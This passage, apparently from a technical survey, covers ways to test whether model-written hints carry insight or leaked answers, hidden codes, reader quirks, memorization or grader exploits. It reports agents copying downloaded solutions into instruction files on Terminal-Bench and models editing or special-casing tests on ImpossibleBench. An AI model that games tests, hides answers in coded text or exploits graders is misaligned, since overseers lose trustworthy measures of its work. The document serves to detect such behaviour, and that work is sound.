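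This rule still permits hints that leave the reader little to think about. Qu and colleagues had o4-mini sort their abstractions into categories and found that training increased the share that gave a step-by-step procedure with no further insight. One such abstraction gives the number of digits in a positive whole number y as floor(log₁₀ y) + 1 and shows how to apply the formula to a power. It would help with many problems, so it isn't an answer leak, though the reader may not understand why the formula works.

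The rule is hard to apply when a question takes only one step of reasoning. One question in Hase and colleagues' experiments asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion" as options. The explanation, that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted, gives the answer away, but it is also the natural thing to say, and avoiding the word would make it worse. Hase and colleagues therefore do not treat a leak as a sign of a bad explanation. People's own explanations produce a recovery rate of 85% on questions like this one, whereas the same rate for hints to competition problems would mean that the hints gave away the answers.

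## Changing the reader or the wording

A code that needs the question gives nothing away to a guesser who sees only the hint. But it still depends on certain words in a certain arrangement, and on a reader that responds to them. Two tests change these while keeping the meaning of the text. One gives the same text to a different model, and the other gives the original model a paraphrase. In both, the tester measures the gain again and works out how much of it remains:

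retained share = gain with the new reader or wording / original gain

A new reader needs its own baseline because it may solve more or fewer questions unaided. If a hint raises the original reader's accuracy from 20% to 60% and the new reader's from 30% to 66%, the gains are 40 and 36 points, so the retained share is 36/40, or 90%.

| Source of the gain | Example | Different reader | Paraphrase |
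|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | "Use the sum and the product" | gain remains if the reader can use the advice | gain remains |
| Plainly stated answer | "The answer is 29" | gain remains | gain remains |
| Private code | two sentences mean option B | gain disappears | gain disappears if the rewording changes the signal |
| Quirk of the reader | a phrase that happens to stop one model from giving up early | gain usually shrinks | gain shrinks if it depended on the exact words |
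| Quirk of the grader | "Put the final number in a box" | gain remains if the new reader has the same habit | gain remains |

A plainly stated answer passes both tests. If the answer is 29, any reader can copy it, and "the result comes to twenty-nine" works as well as "the answer is 29". A thinly disguised answer passes too, since most models can find the tenth prime number or multiply the first number in the question by four and add one. A gain that survives these tests is therefore evidence against a private code or a quirk of one reader, but it doesn't distinguish insight from a leaked answer that any reader can recover.

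### Prompts that people cannot read

Codes and quirks would be a minor worry if models responded only to text that makes sense to people. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed that they don't. The researchers had Vicuna-7B, an early open model, write 100 responses to an ordinary instruction. They then searched for a different string of tokens that made those same responses as probable as possible. The search used the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, tried some of them, and kept the best. This amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the responses to the two prompts:

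KL = E[log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)]

Here p\* is the original instruction, p is the replacement, and d is a response to p\*.

For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of word fragments ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 read the same 100 responses and guessed that the instruction was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" That sensible question had a divergence of 16.3, meaning the model's responses to it were further from the originals. An ordinary rewording can evidently change a model's output a good deal without making it worse, so a paraphrase test should compare scores rather than outputs.

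Some of the garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged whether the responses answered the original instruction, and gave the top mark to Vicuna on 71 of 100 prompts, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The searches for these prompts had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and many of the final prompts still contained recognizable pieces such as "aerate soil", which probably helped the other models.

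Melamed and colleagues then altered the prompts to see what their effects depended on. When they shuffled the tokens, the results varied by model family. For the Pythia models, natural prompts were almost always more sensitive to order than their garbled counterparts. For Vicuna there was no clear difference, and for Mistral the natural prompt was more sensitive in only a quarter of pairs. Replacing a single token with a placeholder for an unknown word generally changed the effect of a garbled prompt more than that of a natural one, so the strange tokens did contribute to the garbled prompts' effects.

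Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested which tokens mattered in 208 garbled ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. About 20% of the tokens could be removed without changing the output. The last token almost never could, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation. For each remaining token, the researchers tried 10,000 common substitutes. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of working substitutes, often unrelated in meaning. Others were keywords with only a few, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". This helps explain the earlier result, because a placeholder for an unknown word is a disruptive replacement even for a filler.

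Shuffling the words of the garbled prompts reduced the overlap with the original continuation to 0.03, where 1 means identical wording. But shuffling natural prompts that had been pruned the same way reduced it to 0.02, so a text that stops working when its words are shuffled isn't necessarily a code.

In later work covering more models, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) built garbled prompts for 17 open models and removed one token at a time. In both garbled and natural prompts, a single token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark. But the garbled prompts used rarer tokens, and a simple classifier could identify them from a few of the model's internal activations. Such a classifier could help screen prompts automatically, but only when the tester has access to the reader's activations.

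In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that many models can use text that people can't read. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate back into the original. Five other models then answered plainly worded questions about the passages. On invented facts, their average accuracy was 98% with the normal passage, 80% with the garbled one, and 54% with the original words shuffled and mixed with special characters. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%.

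More than one model can therefore sometimes read text that people can't. If a writer put an answer into such text, a different reader might still gain from it. Paraphrasing the text would reveal more than changing the reader, because a model that can translate it into plain English would also expose the answer.

Why does a search produce gibberish in the first place? Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, point out that the usual search looks only for text q that makes the desired answer a probable. Nothing in that objective favours ordinary language, and strings of gibberish vastly outnumber sentences. They add a term for how likely the text itself is, and look for text with a low value of

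−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

The second term is the same penalty that the generalization bounds place on improbable prompts. With a small Llama model and 371 answers to factual questions, the method produced text nearly as fluent as the real questions, but the text made the model slightly less confident in the answers than the real questions did. Without the penalty, the search produced gibberish that made the model more confident than the real questions did.

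A language model that writes hints starts with something like this penalty built in, since it rarely produces improbable text. Training on the reader's score can weaken that tendency. Fluent text can also still smuggle in an answer, because this search is designed to find text that leads the model to an answer chosen in advance.

### Readable prompts about nothing relevant

A quirk can also hide in ordinary English. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts deliberately unrelated to the task. The prompts described a persona, a ritual or a style of answering, and a filter rejected any that used words connected with the task, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers kept the prompts that scored best and had the model write variations on them.

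OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of held-out school arithmetic problems with the best off-topic prompts, 88.8% with prompts from an optimizer that was free to discuss the task, and 77.0% with the standard instruction to think step by step. An answer leak can't explain the gain from the off-topic prompts. That gain would pass a test on new questions, but it's hard to call a prompt insight when it contains nothing about arithmetic.

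In an experiment that suggests where such gains come from, they replaced the readable content with strings of digits, punctuation and consonants, keeping only enough English to set the output format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these prompts, 54.4% with the readable ones and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. The persona or ritual was evidently not needed. The formatting instruction might account for much of the improvement, although accuracy fell in another experiment when the researchers removed parts of the readable prompts.

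Replacing the advice with nonsense is also a useful test in itself. It removes the meaning, which a paraphrase would preserve, but keeps the format. If the gain remains, neither insight nor a stated answer can have caused it.

Batorski and colleagues also tried the prompts they had found for OLMo on two smaller models, and concluded that the prompts transfer poorly between models and between tasks. The evidence is much stronger for tasks. OLMo solved only 14.2% of the arithmetic problems with a prompt selected on medical questions, perhaps because the prompt asked for the wrong form of answer. When only the model changed, the smaller models usually scored just 1 to 5 points less than with their own off-topic prompts. The exception was Qwen3.5-0.8B on arithmetic, which fell from 53.2% to 37.8%. But the small losses don't show that a gain carried over, because these models had often gained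 little over the standard prompts from their own.

### What a paraphrase removes

A good paraphrase keeps the advice but changes everything else that might carry a code. Replacing words with synonyms would disrupt a code in which "elegant" stands for option C, but not one based on the number of sentences, so the paraphraser should also merge, split and reorder sentences. The paraphraser shouldn't see the question, because a capable model could solve it and improve the hint. Using several paraphrases reduces the chance that one bad rewording decides the result. The comparison is again an ordinary hint written by a person and paraphrased in the same way.

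Suppose a hint raises a reader's score from 20% to 60%. The reader averages 57% with five paraphrases of the hint, and paraphrasing a hint written by a person lowers the score by about as much. The paraphrases keep 37 of the 40 points gained, or 93%, so the exact wording evidently matters little. If the average instead drops to 24% while the person's hint still works when paraphrased, the original gain probably came from the wording.

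Shuffling the words is a poor substitute for this. It can turn good advice into nonsense while leaving a stated answer readable, as in "is 29 answer the". Capable models can also repair a good deal of damage. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that models often produced valid translations even when random errors had made the instruction illegible to people. The language names and the text to translate were intact, so the models could infer the task from them. A score that holds up after such damage doesn't show that the model understood the instruction or needed one.

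A paraphrase can't remove a code that works through meaning. Batorski and colleagues looked for prompts that made a model choose the first option without telling it to, using themes such as being first. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when a prompt directly ordered it to pick the first answer. With gibberish prompts, the figure was only 56.7%, so the theme mattered. A hint writer could do the same on any question whose answer is A, for example by praising first impressions. A careful paraphrase would keep the praise, so it would probably keep the effect too.

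### Advice for a new reader

Changing the reader is easier than paraphrasing because the text stays the same. Asawa and colleagues did this with their advisors, small models that write advice for each question. They trained each advisor with an inexpensive reader, then used the advisor without further training to advise stronger readers. The table shows each reader's result without and with advice.

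| Task | Original reader | Stronger reader, same family | Reader from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8 → 76.8 | GPT-5.2: 67.2 → 85.6 | – |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity score | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 40.2 → 45.1 |
| Software repair, steps taken (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 | GPT-5: 8.1 → 7.1 |

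Every new reader improved, so private codes can't explain these results. Asawa and colleagues also take the transfer in software repair as a sign that the advice is insightful, and they may be right about that task. One trained advisor told the reader to search the code for the name of the faulty property, which is sensible advice for any programmer and doesn't contain the repair.

The translation results are harder to interpret. Kalamang is a language with very little written material, and the score measures how closely the output matches a reference translation. The three readers scored between 33.1 and 46.2 without advice and between 45.1 and 47.8 with it. The scores would converge like this if the advice contained a draft translation that each reader more or less copied. They would also converge if the advice supplied facts about the language that GPT-5 mostly knew already, which is close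 to the explanation Asawa and colleagues give. Scoring the advisor's own translations would help decide between these explanations.

In their review-writing task, an open disclosure passed the test. The reader didn't know what length each user preferred, and the trained advisor stated it, for example by asking for a 1000-word review. When the reader was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had no part in the training, the average reward for matching the length rose from 0.433 to 0.836 out of 1. Disclosing the length is the point of this task, since the advisor is there to learn what users want. But an advisor that stated the answers to exam questions would transfer to a new reader in the same way.

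In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explicitly use transfer to test for quirks. Their readers answer questions about images. During optimization, a second model looks at the images the reader failed on, describes what is visible, and turns recurring problems into written instructions. The resulting prompts contain advice such as reading a chart's axes and legend before comparing values. The researchers optimized prompts for three readers, then gave the same prompts to a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. Averaged over eight sets of questions, it scored 71.5%, 72.1% and 73.1% with these prompts, compared with 70.3% with a prompt that TextGrad had produced directly for it.

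The borrowed prompts scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than TextGrad's, but TextGrad was a weak baseline. The task consists of reading text in photographs, and TextGrad's prompt included an instruction to ignore any text. Two other methods were applied directly to Qwen3.5-4B. DSPy, another optimizer, reached 72.0%, better than one of the borrowed prompts and about equal to another. The method of Liu and colleagues reached 75.0%, and its lead over the borrowed prompts may reflect advice that suits one reader, quirks, or both. The prompt writer was also a Qwen3.5 model, so it may have shared tendencies with the new reader that helped its prompts transfer.

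### Why transfer is weak evidence of insight

A prompt optimized for one model can help or hurt another. In the largest comparison so far, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimized prompts for chess puzzles and gave the best prompt from each of seven models to seven others. The new reader improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two.

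The prompt that helped its own reader most was Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's, and it harmed five of the seven other models. The prompt from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. The smallest gain equals one puzzle out of 559, but the largest raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any prompt optimized for DeepSeek itself had achieved on average.

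Jev selects a move from the list of legal ones instead of writing text as the other models do, so it can't lose points for an illegal move or a badly formatted answer. An optimizer working on Jev could therefore raise the score only by improving the choice of moves. This may be why the resulting prompt was useful elsewhere, although Lesort and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

A gain can carry over from one reader to another without insight if the two share a quirk. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and many learn from the output of other models, so they tend to share habits. The garbled passages of Duan and colleagues worked on models from several developers. Gains that exploit the grader's quirks are even more likely to carry over, since the grader stays the same. If both readers tend to write their final number in words, the instruction about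 the box helps both.

Good advice can also fail to help a new reader. A reminder to check the sign of every term helps only a reader that often drops minus signs. GPT-5 needed only 8.1 steps to repair software without advice, so it had less room to improve than Gemini 3 Pro. The new reader may also be too weak to use the advice. A model that can't expand (x + y)³ won't benefit from being told to write everything in terms of x + y and xy.

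### Which second reader to choose

The most informative second reader is a model that comes from a different developer than the writer and the original reader, had no part in training the writer or selecting its text, and solves about as many of the questions unaided as the original reader does. Using a different developer's model makes shared quirks less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the new reader took part in the training or selection, it may have learned the code, or the writer may have adapted to that reader's quirks. If its starting score is similar to the original reader's, it has about as much room to improve and is more likely to be able to use the advice.

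Even then, a gain that disappears with the new reader doesn't prove that the writer used a code. The tester can check by giving the new reader hints known to be good, such as ones written by a teacher. If those don't help either, the reader is unsuitable and the result isn't evidence about the writer. If they do help, the original text probably depended on something specific to the first reader. That could be a code, but it could also be a weakness that the advice addressed, and the tester can often tell which by reading the text.

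A different reader is better for checking a suspected open leak. If the reader is stronger than the writer, like the one Qu and colleagues used, leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for a gain. A very weak reader can also be useful. Suppose it solves 2% of the problems unaided. The advice about sums and products might raise that to 4%, since the reader can't do the algebra, while "the answer is 29" might raise it to 95%. A text that helps a weak reader far more than a capable one has probably solved most of the problem for it, by giving either the answer or an intermediate result such as xy = 10.

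## Memorized questions and flawed graders

A prefix can raise a score even when it contains no part of the answer. The reader may have memorized the answer in training, so a reminder is enough for it to produce the answer, or the grader may give credit for something other than a correct solution. Searching the prefix for answers won't detect either problem, so a tester also has to examine the reader and the grader.

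### Completing half a question

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't look up whether it contained a test question. They can instead use the *partial-prompt test*, which involves showing the model the first part of a question and checking whether it writes the rest word for word. A question can continue in many ways, so a model that keeps producing the published wording has almost certainly seen it before.

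In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open models that many researchers use to study mathematical reasoning. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the problem, wrote out a solution and reached the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, continued with a different question about divisors.

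The table shows how often three models completed a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it, in percent.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

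Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. Llama's results show that the missing text is hard to guess, and the LiveMathBench results show that Qwen isn't generally good at guessing it. But the models could complete almost none of Minerva Math, which is older than Qwen2.5, so a benchmark's age isn't the only factor.

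The test works best when much of the question is hidden. With 80% of each MATH-500 problem visible, even Llama completed 17.8% of the problems exactly, because the last few words are often predictable. A low completion rate also doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, because the model may have been trained on a reworded copy or memorized the answer but not the wording. Looking inside the model is not yet a good alternative. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a method that searches a model's internal activations for traces of a text. The method ranked a seen text above an unseen one 54% of the time when the seen text occurred once in the training data and 52% when it occurred twice, where chance is 50%.

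### Why random rewards seemed to work

Reinforcement learning normally rewards correct answers. Wu and colleagues ran the test because several groups had found that Qwen2.5 also improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, or with rewards for certain wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cite a rise of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse.

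Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to memorization and a detail of the training method. The method limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, in their example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. When rewards are random, the only consistent pressure comes from these limits, which push the probability back when it moves outside them. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes from the two sides roughly cancel. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so only the upward push from the lower limit remains. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of outputs that were already likely, which for a memorized problem means the published solution.

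Formatting also contributed to the improvement. The standard chat layout lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training, and much of the improvement only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without that layout.

To test the explanation, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, each a random expression that takes 5 or 10 steps to evaluate. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards produced small, unstable changes that faded as the problems got longer. Reversing the rewards, so that every correct answer counted as wrong and every wrong answer as correct, made the model much worse.

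This fits the memory account but doesn't prove it. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty, and the new problems used a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open and list two rival explanations. Random rewards may strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, or they may help any sufficiently strong model, since some models outside the Qwen family also gained. The evidence that Qwen2.5 memorized much of MATH-500 doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

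### Measuring the gain on newer questions

If meaningless rewards can bring out memorized solutions, a prefix such as "Recall the official solution to this competition problem" may too. It would pass most of the tests described so far. A guesser that sees only the prefix learns nothing from it, a paraphrase works equally well, and another reader trained on the same web pages may also benefit. Held-out questions from the same benchmark don't expose it either, because the reader has probably memorized those as well.

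The gain should therefore be measured on questions newer than both models. The prefix may only be cueing recall if the question is older than the reader, and the writer may remember the answer and leak it if the question is older than the writer. New questions can come from recent competitions or from programs that generate problems with random numbers.

New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes the two gains hard to compare. *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark creators set aside a random part of the benchmark at the start and release it separately, as a matched twin. GSM1k is a twin that researchers wrote afterwards, at considerable cost, for an older set of school arithmetic problems. Suppose a prefix raises a reader's accuracy from 50% to 62% on the published half of a benchmark, and from 40% to 43% on the unpublished half. The halves are equally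 difficult on average, so the 10-point difference without the prefix already suggests memorization. The prefix adds 12 points on the published half but only 3 on the unpublished half, which suggests that it mostly helps the reader remember.

The partial-prompt test checks for recall more directly. The tester gives the reader the first 60% of each old question, with and without the prefix. If the prefix raises the rate of exact completions, it is cueing recall.

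*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set addresses only one of them. Some contamination happens during the test itself, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. For example, a reader with internet access can look up a question published yesterday.

### The same answer in a different place

Fresh questions don't help if the grader is flawed. A prefix can exploit a flawed grader by getting the reader to write a correct answer in a form the grader recognizes, as the instruction about the box does. It can also trigger an error in *answer extraction*, the step in which a program finds the final answer in the output, so that the reader gets credit for an answer it never gave. If the grader is a language model, the prefix can make the output more persuasive without making it more correct.

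Formatting can account for most of a gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one science question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right. Over 500 such questions, this program reported a gain of 30.6 points. A program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place found 9.8 points in the same outputs. The difference is the format gain:

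format gain = gain with the original grader − gain with a grader that accepts either form

Format accounted for 82% of the gain across four pairs of models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The figure was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's program, read the answers. It was 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box, because the original models often didn't use one. A larger pair, with 32 billion parameters per model, gained almost nothing from format because the original model already used the box when asked.

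These gains came from training rather than from a prefix, but the same check works for both. The tester stores the reader's outputs and scores them again with a second program, which takes very little computing. The choice of second program matters, since rescoring the outputs behind the 30.6-point gain gave a gain of 1.0 point with one published extractor and a loss of 1.8 points with another.

A tolerant grader can also hide problems. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) studied prompts that told the model reading them to output only a JSON object (a standard data format). Some reasoning appeared before the object in 2.7% of outputs with the initial prompt, and in 25.7% to 62.2% with prompts from three optimizers. The scoring program skipped the extra text, so the optimized prompts scored higher, but software that expects pure JSON would fail on every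 output that contained it.

Extraction errors can make empty instructions look like an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote the instructions for a model that rated computer code from 1 to 5, with the goal of bringing its ratings closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder, and the model responded with prose that contained no ratings. The extraction program then filled in a 3 for every rating. Because the model had tended to rate too generously under the original instructions, a constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimizer therefore selected the empty instructions.

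### Graders that are language models

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that programs for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models used as graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, for example, one program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error when a writer is rewarded, because the writer can learn to produce more of them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model graders were more accurate than rule-based programs on a fixed collection of outputs, but easier to exploit once another model was trained against them.

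*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a prompt's gain depends on the grader. Readers answered Swiss law exam questions, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers optimized prompts for four readers with either a lenient grader (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3), then had the other grader score the results on 2,541 new questions. The table shows average gains in points.

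| Grader during the search | Gain with the same grader | Gain with the other grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Strict | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Most of the gain remained when the grader changed, so the prompts did more than fit one model's grading. Prompts optimized for the strict grader lost about a quarter of their gain, which Elganayni and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Some of these prompts contained very narrow rules, such as which articles of the criminal code to avoid in a defamation case. In the other direction, the average gain rose, but only because one reader's gain rose from 6.7 to 12.1 points. Without that reader, the average falls slightly, from 5.4 to 4.9.

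But no lawyer graded the answers. Both models might reward a clear outline and a confident tone, in which case the gain would carry over from one to the other without any improvement in the legal reasoning. Rewording the reader's outputs without changing their content and grading them again could reveal this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained against a grader of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain when its answers were rephrased.

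### Choosing a second grader

A second grader should come from a different developer and score the same stored outputs, so that random variation in the reader doesn't affect the comparison. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a gain that passed this check. Llama 3.3 was the grader in both the search and the final evaluation, so the winning prompts might have scored well only with that grader. When models from other families graded the stored outputs, all of them still scored the optimizer's prompts above those of a competing method.

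Adding more graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If n graders have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine graders from seven model families are worth about 2.2. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that the grading is right.

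Human labels help because people are less likely to share a model's blind spots. A few hundred are enough to reveal a large fault if the labelers know the subject and don't know which outputs came with the prefix. Style can sway people too, as it did the crowdworkers who preferred leaky explanations. Questions with exact answers, such as whole numbers, avoid this problem, and a tolerant extractor handles most formatting problems. But exact answers are also the easiest to memorize or smuggle, so these questions need to be new.

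### Answers that arrive with the agent

Competition on a public leaderboard has led to open leaking. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line. In 2026 its organizers published a statement about several submissions.

OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the program file of its agent, OB-1. The organizers removed the agent from the leaderboard, and the company apologized publicly. OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission, but said it hadn't known this was against the rules. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, came with the folder of tests for each task. QuantFlow called this an accident, and the organizers removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.

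ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, which it reads before starting work, so the file works as a prefix. In several attempts, the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and copied it into this file. The solution leaked without a private code or a memorized benchmark. The organizers changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

The organizers' new rules distinguish between the agent's conduct and the developer's. If an agent exploits a loophole, for example by finding a solution online, they call it reward hacking and score that attempt zero. If a developer alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks, they call it cheating and take down the whole submission. Developers must now supply a full record of every successful attempt. A model reviews these records for reward hacking, and developers can challenge its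 findings. The organizers also plan to publish the reviewer so that developers can check their own entries first.

Reviewing attempts one by one can miss cheating that is visible only across many of them. The research group DebugML built an auditing system, Meerkat, to catch it. Meerkat groups similar records, then has an agent search the groups for behaviour that matches a written description. Meerkat found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also recommends using AI to review records, because people can't read them all and spot checks may miss rare cheating.

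### Planting errors

A reviewer can catch only the shortcuts it recognizes. A tester can get around this limit by making the answer key wrong or the task impossible, so that an honest attempt should fail. Any success then reveals a shortcut, even if nobody can tell how it worked.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, did this with programming tasks. Each task has a written description and a set of tests that the program must pass. In the *one-off* version, they changed the expected result of one test so that, for example, it required 3 when the description implied 2. In the *conflicting* version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description when it disagreed with the tests and not to modify the tests.

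A language model made the alterations, so some might not have made the task impossible. For tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, the researchers ran each altered test on the official repair and on the unrepaired program. They discarded the alteration if either program passed, since both should fail. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

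GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote programs that recognized a test and returned the expected result. Hiding the tests reduced the success rate to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Letting models stop and report a faulty task lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models are from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

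Wording matters most for prefixes. Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With a plain instruction to implement the function, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated in more than 85% of cases. When the instructions told them to stop and explain if a test was faulty, the rates fell to 1% and 33%. Yet on the original tasks, scores showed no statistically significant difference across the four versions. Optimizing only for ordinary scores therefore doesn't favor the instructions that reduce cheating, and it can favor the others if some of the tests are faulty. One can check a finished prompt by running the reader on impossible tasks with and without it. A higher pass rate with the prompt means it encourages shortcuts.

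Planted errors can also show whether a hint writer passes on its answer key. Suppose the tester tells the writer that the answer to x + y = 7 and x³ + y³ = 133 is 31, when it is really 29. The quantity to measure is how much more often the reader gives the false answer with the hint z than without it:

P(reader answers 31 | q, z) − P(reader answers 31 | q)

If the reader gives 31 in 1% of attempts unaided and in 45% with the hint, the false answer must have reached the reader through the hint. The advice about sums and products leaves the rate near 1% because it leads the reader to the correct answer, 29. The instruction "take the first number, multiply it by four and add three" and the false intermediate result xy = 9 both raise the rate, the latter because 49 − 18 = 31. The tester doesn't need to recognize the code or decide how much of the solution a hint may give away.

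This works only if the writer relies on the answer key. A writer that solves the problem itself may notice the mistake and leak 29 instead, and a writer that never sees a key can't pass on its false answer. For a prompt optimizer, the tester can put false answers into the feedback on some training questions and check whether the reader repeats them when given the winning prompt. The tester should do this in a separate run, because the errors can damage the prompt. In one of Wahi's systems, a wrong label led the optimizer to delete correct rules about legal compliance.

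Changing the question instead of the answer key tests whether the reader has memorized the answer. If 2²⁴ becomes 2²⁰ in the MATH-500 problem, the correct answer changes from 7 to 5. A reader that still answers 7 is probably reciting a memorized answer, and a prefix that makes this mistake more common is prompting the reader to recall it.

Impossible questions are useful for testing the grader. For example, nobody can determine x² + y² from x + y = 7 alone. If a prefix makes a model grader accept more answers to such questions, the prefix has made the outputs more persuasive. Wahi recommends always keeping a few impossible cases in a test set, so that a perfect score shows that something is wrong. In one system he describes, agents scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, although their true success rate was 68%.

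## Rewards that make handing over the answer unprofitable

Planted errors and held-out questions reveal what a writer has learned to do, but only after its training is over. A developer who controls the training can instead change the reward so that leaking an answer earns less than explaining how to find it. One such reward penalizes text that the reader finds improbable, another penalizes solutions that depend on the text, and several penalize disclosures that a judge notices, though each leaves some way to cheat.

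### Penalizing steps the student would not expect

In Cetin and colleagues' method, a teacher model is given a solution and explains it. A student then trains on the question, the explanation and the solution, in that order. The aim is reasoning that a student could have produced from the question alone. Keeping the answer secret would be pointless, because the student's training text includes it anyway.

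The reward comes from a student model that doesn't have to solve anything. A program puts the teacher's explanation t between the question q and the solution s, and reads off the probability that the student gives to each token. The reward is

reward = S − λK

S = average of log P(s | q, t) + α × the lowest value

K = average of KL(teacher ‖ student) + α × the highest value

S is computed over the tokens of the solution and is high when the explanation makes them likely. K compares two distributions at each token of the explanation: the teacher's, which takes the solution into account, and the student's, which depends only on the question and the explanation so far. K is high when the explanation takes steps to which the student assigns low probability. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

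Suppose a multiple-choice question has a 200-token solution and a 1,000-token explanation, and the student gives the right letter, B, a probability of 25%. If the teacher announces B before any reasoning supports it, the divergence at that token is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. In return, the B in the solution goes from 25% to near certainty, which is also worth 1.39 nats. If B was the least likely token in the solution and is the most surprising one in the explanation, then

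benefit = 1.39/200 + 0.01 × 1.39 = 0.021

cost = 3 × (1.39/1,000 + 0.01 × 1.39) = 0.046

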